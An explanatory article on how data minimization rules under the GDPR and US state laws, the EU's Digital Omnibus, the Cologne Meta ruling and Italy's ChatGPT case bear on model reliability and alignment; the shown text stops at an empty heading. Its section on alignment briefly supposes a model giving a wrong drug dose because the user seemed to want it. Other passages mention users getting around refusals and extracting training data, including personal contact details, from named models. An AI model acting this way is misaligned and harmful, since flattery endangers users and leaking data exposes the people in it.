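# Data minimization rules and their effect on model reliability and alignment

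## What data minimization rules require, and what reliability and alignment mean

Data minimization is the legal rule that an organization may use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. In the European Union, it is a core principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. Several US states have their own versions. Legislators had customer files and medical records in mind when they wrote these rules, but the rules also cover the text, images and records that companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. For years, developers have improved their models largely by training them on more data.

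Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about how data minimization rules affect models. Some think a model trained on less data about people contains less information and makes more errors, so protecting privacy makes it less reliable. Others think protecting privacy also improves safety, because data that a developer never collected cannot leak out of the model or train it to behave badly. A more cautious group thinks the amount of data removed matters less than which data are removed. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing what the rules require, which is less than many people assume, and what "reliable" and "aligned" mean for a model.

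### The wording of the rules

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes for which an organization processes them. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, including public posts and online identifiers such as the number in a browser cookie. A company that copies a public web page with somebody's name on it is therefore handling personal data, regardless of who put the name there. Processing covers almost anything done with data, including training a model.

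The text requires data to be "adequate" as well as "necessary", so it sets a minimum as well as a maximum and does not treat less data as better in itself. Most discussion focuses on "necessary", the maximum. But a hospital that builds a warning system on records too thin to tell sick patients from healthy ones has a problem under the same clause as a hospital that hoards records it never uses.

Both limits depend on the purpose. A home address seems unnecessary for predicting which patients will develop sepsis tonight, but almost any data can seem relevant to building a general-purpose language model. Much of the legal argument about AI concerns how broadly developers may describe their own projects. The developer also carries the burden of proof, since Article 5(2) requires organizations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. Breaching the basic principles can lead to a fine of up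 to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. EU law protects special category data, such as data about health, ethnicity, religion and political opinions, more strictly, and Article 9 prohibits processing it unless an exception applies.

California's version is looser. The California Consumer Privacy Act requires a business's collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purposes for which the business collected it, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context of collection. A company that discloses broad purposes early therefore has some flexibility, though the state's privacy regulations tie the permitted purposes to what a consumer would reasonably expect.

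Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect on October 1, 2025 and covers processing from April 1, 2026, goes further. A company may collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide or maintain a specific product or service that the consumer has requested. California instead judges necessity against the purpose the company itself disclosed. For sensitive data, Maryland's standard rises to "strictly necessary", and the Act bans selling such data. Under these rules, a company would have trouble justifying collecting extra customer details just for training.

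The California and Maryland laws, however, both exclude publicly available information from their definitions of personal data. That exclusion probably matters more for large language models than any difference between "reasonably" and "strictly". A developer that scrapes public web pages has a minimization duty in Europe, but mostly not in California or Maryland.

### The necessity test for AI models

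Besides minimization, the GDPR requires an organization to have a legal ground for using personal data at all. Asking for consent is unworkable when the data come from billions of web pages, so AI developers mostly rely on legitimate interest. This ground, in Article 6(1)(f), allows the use of personal data without consent if the use is necessary for a legitimate interest and people's rights do not outweigh that interest. A court in Cologne accepted it in 2025 for Meta's training on public posts. At the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, examined what AI developers must do to rely on this ground. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out a three-step test.

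The developer first states its interest, which must be lawful, clearly and precisely articulated, and real and present. Building a conversational agent to assist users would qualify, as would improving threat detection in an information system. A possible future use for the data would be too speculative.

The regulator then applies the necessity test, which is where data minimization comes in. It considers whether the processing will serve the interest and whether there is a less intrusive way to serve it. The EDPB tells regulators to pay particular attention to the amount of personal data and whether it is proportionate to the interest, "in light of the data minimisation principle". Suppose a retailer wants to train a customer-service agent on five years of chat transcripts. The transcripts clearly help, so the processing meets the first part of the test. But one year of transcripts might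 be enough, or five years with the customers' names masked. If an agent trained on masked transcripts handles complaints just as well, the names are not necessary.

In a 2023 judgment about Meta, the Court of Justice of the EU asked whether a company could reasonably achieve its aim "just as effectively" by means that restrict people's rights less. An alternative that produces a markedly worse model does not obviously meet that test. The legal answer therefore depends at least partly on training the model both ways and comparing the results.

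Data that a model really needs for its purpose pass the necessity test as written, so the simplest complaint against minimization, that it forces developers to give up data their models need, is wrong about that test. Developers might still lose needed data if regulators misjudge what a model needs, or if a cautious legal department deletes more than the law requires because nobody can say in advance which of a trillion words will matter. The loss might also come from another part of the law, because necessary data can still fail at the next step, and individuals can still object to the use of data about them.

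The next step is the balancing test, in which the regulator weighs the developer's interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. What those people could reasonably expect is an important factor. The considerations the EDPB lists include whether the data were public, what privacy settings the source website offered, whether the person had any relationship with the developer, and whether the person knew the data were online. If the balance goes against the developer, it can try to change the result with mitigating measures, but these have to go beyond what the GDPR already requires.

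The opinion also gives developers an incentive to train on less personal data. The EDPB held that regulators cannot assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. It is anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it, through direct extraction or ordinary queries, is insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. If a developer can show this, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, even if the original training was unlawful, as long as running it involves no other personal data. If the developer cannot show this, unlawful training may affect whether deploying the model is lawful, and another company that deploys it should check where the data came from. The EDPB lists limiting data collection and making people harder to identify among the ways to support a claim of anonymity.

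These rules do not cap the size of a dataset. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, states in *AI and GDPR* (2025) that minimization "does not prevent the use of large training datasets", though developers should generally select and clean the data to avoid processing personal data needlessly. The CNIL also relaxed the requirement to state a purpose, so a developer of a general-purpose system who cannot foresee every use may describe the type of system and illustrate its main functions. It urged developers to make their models anonymous where this does not compromise what the models are for. On this reading, the rule governs what goes into a dataset far more than how big the dataset is. The CNIL is one of Europe's leading regulators, and its reading counts against the argument that minimization starves models of data. However, its guidance does not bind courts or other countries'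 regulators, and a stricter authority could read "necessary" more narrowly.

### Three ways to minimize a hospital dataset

"Using less data" can mean quite different things. Suppose a hospital wants to train a model to warn nurses when a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It has records on 100,000 past patients, each containing the patient's name, home address, exact date of birth, ethnicity, diagnoses, hourly measurements such as heart rate and temperature, and doctors' notes.

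Record removal means leaving out whole documents or people. Suppose the hospital removes the records of 3,000 patients who objected to the use of their data. The other 97,000 records keep all their detail, and if the people who left resemble those who stayed, the model sees 3% fewer examples and will probably perform much the same. If the two groups differ, the overall percentage removed can be a poor guide to the effect. For example, if 400 of the patients have sickle cell disease and half of those object, the hospital loses only 0.2% of its records but half of those the model could have used to learn about sepsis in people with that disease.

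With attribute removal, the hospital keeps records for all 100,000 patients but deletes, coarsens or masks details about them. It strips out names and addresses, blanks the names of relatives in the doctors' notes, and turns dates of birth into five-year age bands. Surnames don't help predict sepsis, so deleting them doesn't make the model less accurate. The age bands can, because they group a three-day-old baby with a four-year-old, and their normal heart rates differ a great deal. The model may do well without ethnicity, but removing it makes it harder for the hospital to check whether the alarm works equally well across ethnic groups.

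The hospital can also transform the records and train on the result. It might replace names with code numbers and store the key separately (pseudonymization), add random noise to the measurements, or generate synthetic data, which describes artificial patients who resemble the real ones in aggregate. Other methods change the training process instead. The best known is differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the finished model. The protection a transformation gives depends on its details. For example, code numbers do little to hide a patient whose notes mention a job that no one else in the county has.

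Developers also remove data for reasons unrelated to privacy, and much of the experimental evidence comes from those cases. Suppose the hospital adds medical textbooks to its training data. A publisher may opt out on copyright grounds, asking that its textbook not be used for training, and a filter for harmful content might cut a chapter on growing dangerous bacteria. Neither removes any patients from the data. Now suppose a woman describes her own infection, under her own name, on a public forum whose owner doesn't object to AI training. Minimization might exclude her post, though a copyright opt-out or safety filter would not.

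Copyrighted text and personal data overlap. A newspaper that opts out removes articles containing many facts about named politicians, athletes and defendants. An experiment with copyright opt-outs therefore provides some evidence about the effects of losing personal data. How far its results apply depends on what the researchers removed, how much personal data it contained, and why they removed it.

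### Where EU law stands

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One of them, a new Article 88c of the GDPR, would state explicitly that developing and operating AI can rely on legitimate interest as a legal basis. According to ztfr.eu's commentary *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, the Commission included data minimization, greater transparency and an unconditional right to object as safeguards.

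The Council of the EU, in which the governments of the member states negotiate, then changed course more than once. Its compromise text of 15 April 2026 rejected the new article. Agence Europe reported the rejection as final in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, but by 22 June the idea was back in a draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). In September a further draft leaked, with the provision renumbered as Article 88bis. ETUCE, the European teachers' union federation, protested in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the drafters had removed the Commission's protections on minimization, transparency and the right to object, along with an exclusion for children. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that a right to object reappeared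 in the last compromise text before the deal. The governments settled their position, Council document ST 14756/26, on 21 October 2026 and announced it the same day in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

Article 88bis would allow organizations to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that many providers already rely on this ground and that the article would settle a legal dispute in their favor. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 of the GDPR would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground.

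The Commission's wording on minimization seems not to have survived. *AI* (2026), a reading of the adopted text by the Austrian privacy campaigners noyb, finds only references to Article 21 and to Article 24, the general duty to put technical and organizational measures in place. Both apply anyway, so according to noyb the new article requires no material safeguards of its own. The June draft's recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, listed safeguards for developers to consider, such as greater transparency, an unconditional right to object and privacy-preserving training techniques, but not data minimization.

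That omission would perhaps not change very much, since Article 5(1)(c) would still apply to AI as it does to everything else, and the June draft stated that the GDPR's other requirements and principles stood. The law would lose an express reminder that minimization applies to AI in particular. The larger worry for noyb is that the law would now presume that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's rights, and ETUCE feared the same of the leaked draft. Cornelißen, however, argues that the balancing test stays under the adopted text because it is part of Article 6(1)(f). The June draft supports that reading, as it made an exception where people's interests, especially children's, prevail. But a company can more easily defend a ground that the statute names than one it has to argue for, so the critics may be right about the practical effect even if they overstate the legal one.

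Under the June draft, a developer carrying out the balancing test would also have to consider whether its interest benefits the people in the data and society at large, for instance because the data are necessary for detecting and removing bias, or because the processing aims at accurate and safe outputs. If the final law keeps that idea, evidence that certain data make a model more accurate would help a developer show necessity and support its case in the balancing test.

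For special category data the Council wants a narrower exception. Web-scale datasets inevitably contain some health details and political opinions that nobody set out to collect. Cornelißen reports that such data could remain in training sets only incidentally and as a residue. A company that finds them must delete them, and if deletion is technically impossible it must keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The June draft spelled out more of the mechanics. Developers were to take measures against collecting such data in the first place, for example by filtering, and to document their assessment. The fallback was for cases in which removal would take manifestly disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model. The exception did not extend to sensitive details that users type into a finished system. (Sensitive data that a developer wants on purpose, in order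 to find bias, fall under a separate provision, Article 4a of the EU's AI Act.)

The scope of the rules also depends on what counts as personal data. The Council declined to narrow that definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It did add an article on pseudonymization. According to Cornelißen, pseudonymized data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. If the sepsis hospital gave coded records to an AI company that could not decode them, the company might have no minimization duty for those records.

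All of this is a negotiating position and not law, so for now the GDPR applies as it stands. Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and only then can the two institutions and the Commission begin to negotiate a final text, as Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Agreement looks difficult. In early October the two members of Parliament in charge, Marina Kaljurand and Aura Salla, were working through more than 1,500 amendments, and they want opposite things. Ströbele Romero quotes Kaljurand refusing any compromise on data protection and Salla calling for real deregulation.

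### What makes a model reliable or aligned

Developers usually build a language model in two stages, and personal data enter at both. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and gains most of its knowledge. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as model answers, human ratings and conversations with users, to shape how it responds. A rule that reduces the number of web pages in the training data therefore mainly affects what the model knows, while limits on keeping users' conversations have more effect on how it behaves.

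Reliability is a loose term that includes how often a model gets things right, but an average can conceal a lot. Bias means systematic differences in a model's errors or treatment across groups of people. For example, the hospital's alarm might miss 100 of 1,000 sepsis cases, a rate of 10%. If it missed 72 of the 900 cases in one group and 28 of the 100 cases in a smaller group, that overall rate would conceal error rates of 8% and 28%.

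Robustness is how well a model works when its inputs are unusual, misleading or hostile, or when its training data have been corrupted. The alarm might work well until the hospital buys a new brand of heart monitor or a doctor misspells the name of a drug. Someone could also slip false records into the training data so that the model learns the wrong patterns. A model can score very well on a standard test and still fail under both kinds of problem.

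Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and puts its confidence in each at 90%. If 90 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 are right, there is a gap of 20 percentage points, and the model is overconfident. To get one figure for a whole test, researchers commonly sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

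calibration error = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

If the same model gave another 100 answers at 60% confidence and got 55 right, the gap for those answers would be 5 points and the error over all 200 answers would be 12.5 points. A model can do well on this measure without being accurate. For example, a model that answers yes-or-no questions at random and reports 50% confidence every time will be almost perfectly calibrated. A model trained on less data could therefore be less accurate but no worse calibrated, provided that its confidence fell along with its accuracy.

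Alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its developers and users intend, including when it could do harm. A model can do well on everything above and still be misaligned. It may be able to give the correct dose of a drug but give a wrong one because the user seemed to want it, or it may give accurate instructions to someone who has just said they plan to poison a relative. More medical knowledge would fix neither problem, and in the second case that knowledge makes the model's answer dangerous. Developers look for such behavior partly by reading records of users' conversations with their models, which often contain a lot of personal data.

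## The case that limiting data makes models less reliable

The companies that train large models are the main source of the argument that privacy limits make those models worse. Google set out a full version in *GDPR & AI*, a paper that its German subsidiary sent to Germany's Federal Ministry of Finance on 4 March 2025, according to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), Google's entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists. Google does not present the argument step by step, but at its strongest it runs roughly like this:

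1. Models improve with more data, and with more varied data.
2. Minority languages, rare diseases and uncommon situations sit in the thin tail of the data, where each topic has only a few examples.
3. Legal limits on personal data remove a larger share of the tail than of everything else.
4. So a model trained under those limits fails more often, and it fails most often for people whom the data already underrepresented.

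Google calls dataset size "essential for model quality, for mitigating bias, and for ensuring model safety". It also argues that personal data do more than make a dataset larger. Biographies on Wikipedia, job titles on professional websites and newspaper commentary teach a model how language describes people and their relationships, and a model has to get names right when it writes about a historical event. Google says that masking or filtering out such details can hurt a model's grasp of language.

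A loss that looks small overall can be large for a rare group, as with the sickle cell patients at the sepsis hospital. If a developer with a billion posts in German and 200,000 in Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany, loses 100,000 from each, the German collection shrinks by 0.01% and the Sorbian one by half. A test of average performance would barely show the change, because so few of its questions would be in Sorbian.

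Data limits would probably remove a larger share of rare material than of common material. Someone who describes living with a rare disease discloses health data, which EU law protects more strictly than ordinary personal data. In a small language, personal posts may make up most of the everyday writing online. Filters also make mistakes. Google describes one that was built to remove a certain identifier but also deleted numerical coordinates a model needed for understanding geometry. A filter that handles unfamiliar names badly would probably make more such mistakes in the languages with the least text. Google warns that removing every possible reference to sensitive matters would produce models that "do not accurately represent minority groups or cultures".

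Google cites no experiment for its claim about dataset size and gives no figures for the filter. It also has a commercial stake, since it sells products built on these models. According to its register entry, it spent about €1.2 million on lobbying in Germany in 2024.

Other industry lobbying relies less on claims about reliability than one might expect. In September 2026, thirteen organizations, mostly from central and eastern Europe, wrote to the EU's governments about the Digital Omnibus. In the letter, IVSZ's *Getting the Digital Omnibus right*, they asked the governments to restore an explicit legal basis for AI development to the GDPR's articles, after a compromise text had moved it to a recital. They also objected to having to find and erase stray sensitive data, which they thought would shift effort from reducing risks to documenting them. They cited legal certainty and competitiveness,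 and did not claim that models trained on less personal data make more errors. The signatories include employers' federations and AI trade associations, so they have a commercial stake too. Good evidence about reliability would have helped their case, although a letter about legal drafting may not be the place for it.

### The Cologne ruling

Meta made a narrower version of the argument, and a court accepted it. In June 2024 the company said it would train its Llama language models on European users' public content on Facebook and Instagram. *AI hot mess* (Pesch, 2025) quotes Meta's explanation that its AI would work better for Europeans if it learned from data that "reflect their cultures, languages and history". Meta postponed the training after the Irish regulator raised concerns, then announced in April 2025 that it would start on 27 May.

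On 12 May the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organization of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction to stop Meta from training AI on content that adult users had made public, such as posts, comments and photos. The request did not cover users' exchanges with Meta's AI, known as flywheel data, which Meta also planned to train on. The organization argued that Meta had not shown the training to be necessary, that the dataset would unlawfully include special category data, and that pooling Facebook and Instagram data broke the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data. The court heard the case on 22 May and dismissed it the next day.

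The court held that the Digital Markets Act's ban covers deliberately linking data about the same person, and that putting partly de-identified data from two platforms into one unstructured training set does not do that. The necessity test took more argument, and Meta had the burden of proof. Meta had said its purpose was to build a conversational assistant adapted to regional customs, and the court had no doubt that European users' posts would help with that. The parties disputed whether something less intrusive would work as well. The consumer organization suggested anonymized data, synthetic data or the flywheel data alone. It also argued that Meta had to justify every data point.

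The court rejected each suggestion. According to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the judges accepted Meta's argument that using anonymized data, or flywheel data alone, would result in an "inferior product", and saw no sufficiently reliable alternative. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that Meta had credibly shown that it examined synthetic data and found it less suitable. Moos (2025) notes that the court did not think it had to question each data point. European regulators had already accepted that legitimate interest can justify AI training, and the judges reasoned that conditions no developer could meet would make that permission worthless. Loschelder (2025) quotes a passage in which the judges had no doubt that training needs large amounts of data. They also considered it impractical to anonymize datasets of that size.

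The ruling depended largely on the purpose Meta chose. An assistant meant to know regional customs needs regional posts almost by definition, and the court rejected scraping the open web as an alternative partly because Meta wanted regional data. Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta’s AI training* (2025) praises the ruling for treating broad, representative European datasets as essential to culturally relevant AI, but the court did not have to decide whether a model without them would be less reliable at anything else.

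Still, even a critic of the training agreed with the judges in principle that it was necessary to use the data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner told the court of serious concerns about whether the training was lawful, according to Pesch, and announced plans to stop it in Germany, but dropped them after the ruling. The commissioner doubted the necessity only of especially intrusive details such as license plates and credit card numbers.

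The court relied heavily on Meta's safeguards in the balancing test. Meta would use only posts that were already public. It had notified users in its apps and by email, and they had about six weeks to object through a form the court found easy to use. They could also make their posts or accounts private. heise online's *Cologne ruling* lists the identifiers covered by Meta's de-identification measures, including full names, email and postal addresses, phone numbers, bank accounts and license plates.

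The court acknowledged gaps in the protection. De-identification did not make the data anonymous, and faces in photos stayed visible. A person who appears in someone else's post depends on that user to object or make the post private. The court held that, in untargeted AI training, the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data applies to data about such people only once they ask for its removal. It was unsure enough about this to suggest that the question might be referred to the Court of Justice of the EU in a full trial. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable", heise online reports.

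The ruling is weaker evidence about models because it came from summary proceedings. The court decided only eleven days after the application. Meta had to show only that its claims were slightly more likely true than not, and the judges could not refer questions to the Court of Justice. Pesch also criticizes the court for relying on a Meta product manager's informal statements and describing them as formal declarations, which German law punishes if they are false. Pesch's account of the hearing comes from two people who attended, one of them on the consumer organization's side. Pesch stresses that nothing suggests the manager's statements were false. A second German court, in Schleswig, dismissed a similar application in August 2025 for lack of urgency, so it did not settle the matter either.

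### Objections and replies

The first premise is weakened by the diminishing returns of adding data. If, for illustration, a model's error fell by 5% every time its training data doubled, losing a random 3% of the data would raise the error by only about 0.2%. Google itself writes that personal data typically make up a small fraction of training data, so an argument based on quantity alone is weak. Pesch also doubts the quality of Meta's data, calling user-generated content a "digital garbage dump", but allows that some of it, such as images with captions, may be valuable.

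Defenders of the argument can answer that they are worried about individual languages, not the average. If the same rule held within a single language, removing nine tenths of its text would raise the model's error in that language by about 19%. The real increase might be smaller, because models transfer much of what they learn from one language to another, although they cannot learn Sorbian customs from Spanish posts.

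This reply depends on the second premise, specifically on how much of the tail is personal data. Plenty of it is not, such as EU laws published in Maltese and medical textbooks that describe rare diseases without naming patients. A developer could collect more of this material before using anyone's Facebook posts. But statutes teach a model very little about how Maltese speakers joke or complain, which is roughly why Meta wants the posts. How much this matters for reliability depends on what the model is used for. Misunderstanding a patient's description of chest pain is a worse failure than missing a joke, and everyday posts could plausibly help a model avoid both.

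The third premise is at odds with the law, which sets no cap on the size of a dataset. Data that have no substitute should be the easiest for a developer to defend under the necessity test. Google concedes that minimization "doesn't necessarily mean using small data volumes", and asks regulators to read "necessary" as including the volumes that robust training requires. If they do, little of the conflict remains. That reading largely prevailed in Cologne, and Meta began training on the day it had planned.

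Google replies that it is worried about rigid application of the rule, since nobody can safely assume in advance which data a model needs. Showing that data are necessary also does not remove every limit. Special category data need a separate exception, so the premise is stronger for rare diseases than for minority languages. People who object also leave gaps in the data, and these may be larger in some groups than in others.

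Although Meta won the Cologne case, the ruling gives limited support to the claim that limiting data makes models less reliable. The court accepted that a model trained on anonymized data would be an "inferior product", but it did so without a measurement of how much worse the model would be, at which tasks or for whom. Such a model might get regional slang wrong, or it might give wrong answers about medicines. The training that the court allowed also used minimized data. Meta had agreed to leave out the posts of people who objected and to de-identify the rest, and it evidently still expected a useful product. That expectation fits poorly with Google's warning about masking names, although names probably matter more in an encyclopedia article than under a holiday photo.

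The law required Meta only to make its claim plausible, and training a large model twice to settle a lawsuit would be very expensive. But Meta could have spent much less by training small models in matched pairs, one with its users' posts and one without. Researchers have measured compliance gaps this way.

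## The case that limiting data makes models safer

Opponents of the EU's AI amendments talk far more about fundamental rights than about how models behave, but their objections, together with privacy regulators' existing powers, also support a three-part argument about safety. First, developers who must justify their data will have to examine them and will discard the worst. Second, a model cannot reveal or misuse data it was never given. Third, privacy regulators can hold an AI company accountable by investigating it, ordering it to delete data and halting its service.

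### The objections to the EU's amendments

Two days after the governments agreed on Article 88bis, noyb called it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The group objects that the article covers any processing "in the context of AI", even of data about people who have never been customers of an AI company and of chats they wrote decades ago. Its founder, Max Schrems, expects the largest companies to benefit most, because they have collected the most data.

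noyb also points out that leading figures at AI companies are warning of enormous risks from their own products. This is a fair point about the burden of proof. A company that considers its product very dangerous is in a poor position to ask the law to presume that its interests outweigh everyone else's. But the warnings don't show that personal data cause the danger. The gravest ones concern things like cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and keeping holiday photos out of the training data would do little about any of them.

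EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objected to an early Council draft in *Assessment of the first draft*. That draft already contained the duty to delete stray sensitive data unless this took disproportionate effort. EDRi accepted that this was stricter than the Commission's proposal, but complained that sensitive data could still remain inside AI systems. (It then recommended keeping the Commission's text, which is hard to square with its own comparison.)

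EDRi's more useful objection is that the purpose of training an AI system is whatever the finished system will do. Companies increasingly treat training as a purpose in itself, and almost any data are relevant to that. On EDRi's view, a company building a customer-service agent would have to show that the agent needs the data, which is a much harder test. This test works less well for general-purpose models, whose developers cannot list every use in advance.

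### A duty to look at the data

Under data minimization rules, a developer has to explain why it needs a dataset, which requires knowing what is in it. Suppose a developer wants to train a model on ten million forum posts. It has to state a purpose, sample the posts, decide which kinds of personal data the purpose requires and record its reasons. In the sample, it finds threads where users publish strangers' home addresses and accuse them of crimes. It drops these threads, which are invasive, abusive and quite possibly false, because no plausible purpose requires them. Without the rules, it might have copied the whole forum unread. This worry is realistic, since researchers auditing large web datasets have found hateful content in them.

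Scrutiny can change what a company does with its data. The Irish regulator secured a pause of nearly a year in Meta's training plans, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). When Meta resumed, it had added output filtering and strengthened the safeguards that helped it win in court in Cologne.

However, personal data and bad data only partly overlap. A search for personal data could miss an essay that calls for violence against an ethnic group without naming anyone. It would flag a careful newspaper profile of a politician, and a developer that removed the profile would lose accurate text. The selection argument is strongest for text that is both personal and bad, such as the forum threads.

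Companies can also turn a duty to justify data into paperwork by choosing the data first and writing the reasons afterwards. Pesch thinks the Cologne court made this too easy for Meta. The night before the hearing, the Irish regulator announced in a one-page press release that Meta could go ahead if it took certain measures. The release cited no provision of the GDPR, yet people who attended the hearing told Pesch that the judges thought they would have to follow the regulator's assessment. The judges' ruling also never mentioned Llama or what the trained models were for. Pesch considers that a serious gap, because the risk depends on how a model is used. People could extract a stranger's posts from Llama itself, while a voice-transcription feature might give them no way to do so.

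Pesch also reports that the judges told the hearing Meta's plan would clearly violate the Digital Markets Act, and suggested delaying the training by two or three months or starting with one platform. They ruled the other way the next day. As Pesch accepts, judges may change their minds, and the suggestion that they felt pressure not to obstruct AI is speculation. The complaint about thin evidence is stronger. EDRi has a similar worry about the Council's draft, whose vague reference to "appropriate safeguards" might let companies justify reusing data by pointing to generic security measures.

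Pesch would address the paperwork problem by demanding test results. The GDPR already allows a company to train models purely for research, so it could measure how much personal data they leak before releasing anything. It could also use these models to make the comparison missing from the Cologne case. The duty to justify data would probably improve datasets if regulators and courts asked for such results, but companies may only write better justifications if they can satisfy the duty by describing good intentions.

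### What a model never saw

Developers can train a model to refuse requests for phone numbers, or filter the numbers out of its answers, but users often find ways around both. Nobody can extract a number that was never in the training data. Safety researchers use the same reasoning when they remove dangerous knowledge from training data.

The risk that models will leak training data is well established. Pesch lists studies in which researchers extracted training data from GPT-2 in 2021 and from GPT-4, Claude and Llama 3 in 2025. The extracted data included personal contact details. Pesch adds that most findings do not carry over from one model to another and that researchers know little about how well preventive measures work. A developer can therefore be much more confident that it left a phone number out of the training data than that a model trained on the number will never repeat it.

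Opt-outs alone do not achieve this, because they don't cover what others post about a person who has objected. According to Meta's information page, as Pesch quotes it, Meta also does not train on private messages with friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI. One person can therefore expose the messages of another who has objected. A developer that leaves out a whole category of data protects even people who never heard of the opt-out form.

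A model can still infer information left out of its training data. Suppose 10% of a city's residents belong to an ethnic minority, but 60% of the residents of one district do. A model that has only a patient's district can raise its estimate that the patient belongs to the minority from 10% to 60%, without any record of the patient's ethnicity. Pesch warns that such proxies for sensitive data can produce unforeseen biases. Many models can also search the web, so they may retrieve a fact that a developer removed from the training data when a user asks for it.

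Defenders can reply that inference has limits. A model cannot work out a random phone number from someone's prose style, so exposure is a good argument for removing phone numbers, addresses and one-off private events. It is a weaker argument for removing data on ethnicity, religion or health, which correlate with many other things about a person. These are, however, among the data that EU law protects most strictly.

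Leaving personal data out of training can also lead a model to invent false details instead of repeating true ones. Pesch argues that anyone worried about a model repeating true personal data should worry even more about it inventing false data. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained to Poland's regulator about biographical details that ChatGPT had made up. If a developer removes someone's real biography and the model still answers questions about them, such errors could become more common. The developer would also have to train the model to respond "I don't know" when it lacks the information.

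### Italy's action against ChatGPT

The accountability argument relies on powers that already exist. Article 58 of the GDPR lets regulators demand information, audit companies, order them to erase data and ban them from processing it. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used several of these powers against OpenAI.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, when it had no establishment in the EU. On 20 March 2023, a bug let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, citing the bug and wider concerns about legal basis, transparency and children, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). OpenAI then took ChatGPT offline in Italy.

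*ChatGPT* (2023) sets out the Garante's conditions for lifting the ban. By 30 April, OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data and cite consent or legitimate interest, rather than its contract with users, as the legal ground for training. It also had to let people correct or erase false statements that ChatGPT made about them, let non-users object to the use of their data, and ask users their age. Later in the year, OpenAI had to run a media campaign and introduce a proper age verification system.

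ChatGPT returned on 28 April. Privacy Laws & Business's *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists what OpenAI said it had changed:

- It expanded its privacy policy and made it accessible before sign-up.
- It greeted returning Italian users with links to the policy and to a notice about training.
- It let anyone opt out of processing through an online form.
- It gave people a way to have information erased if they considered it inaccurate.
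- It let all European users keep their chats out of training.

Some of these changes were weaker than they sound. The Fix's *Why ChatGPT is back in Italy and what its return tells us* describes the age check as a green button that users clicked to confirm that they were 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent. The form for objecting to training asked for detailed personal information and for prompts showing that ChatGPT had processed the person's data, according to ThePrint, so people had to give OpenAI more data to stop it from using what it had. None of the Garante's published conditions required OpenAI to retrain its model on less data.

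The Garante continued its investigation and on 2 November 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It found that OpenAI had not reported the bug to the regulator, had not shown that it identified a legal ground before training began, had informed people poorly, had no system for checking ages and had never run the campaign ordered in 2023. The Garante did not charge OpenAI with breaching data minimization. OpenAI defended its privacy record and argued that the decision undermined Italy's ambitions in AI, according to Dataconomy's *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT* (2024).

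On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision because the wrong regulator had made it. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with its only EU establishment in one country answers mainly to that country's regulator for cross-border processing. Ireland's regulator had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The Garante had sent the continuing violations to Ireland but argued that it could still punish those that had ended by then. In Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judge rejected that distinction and held that any case without a final decision had to move. The judge considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law.

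It is unclear who can now rule on the allegations against OpenAI. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take them over. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Christakis and Monga doubt that this regulator can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland. If they are right, no regulator can punish that conduct. They warn that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company under investigation by a dozen European authorities, could escape pending fines by setting up an EU establishment and having it recognized in time. In June 2026 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, could still appeal to the country's supreme court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026).

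### How far a privacy regulator's powers reach

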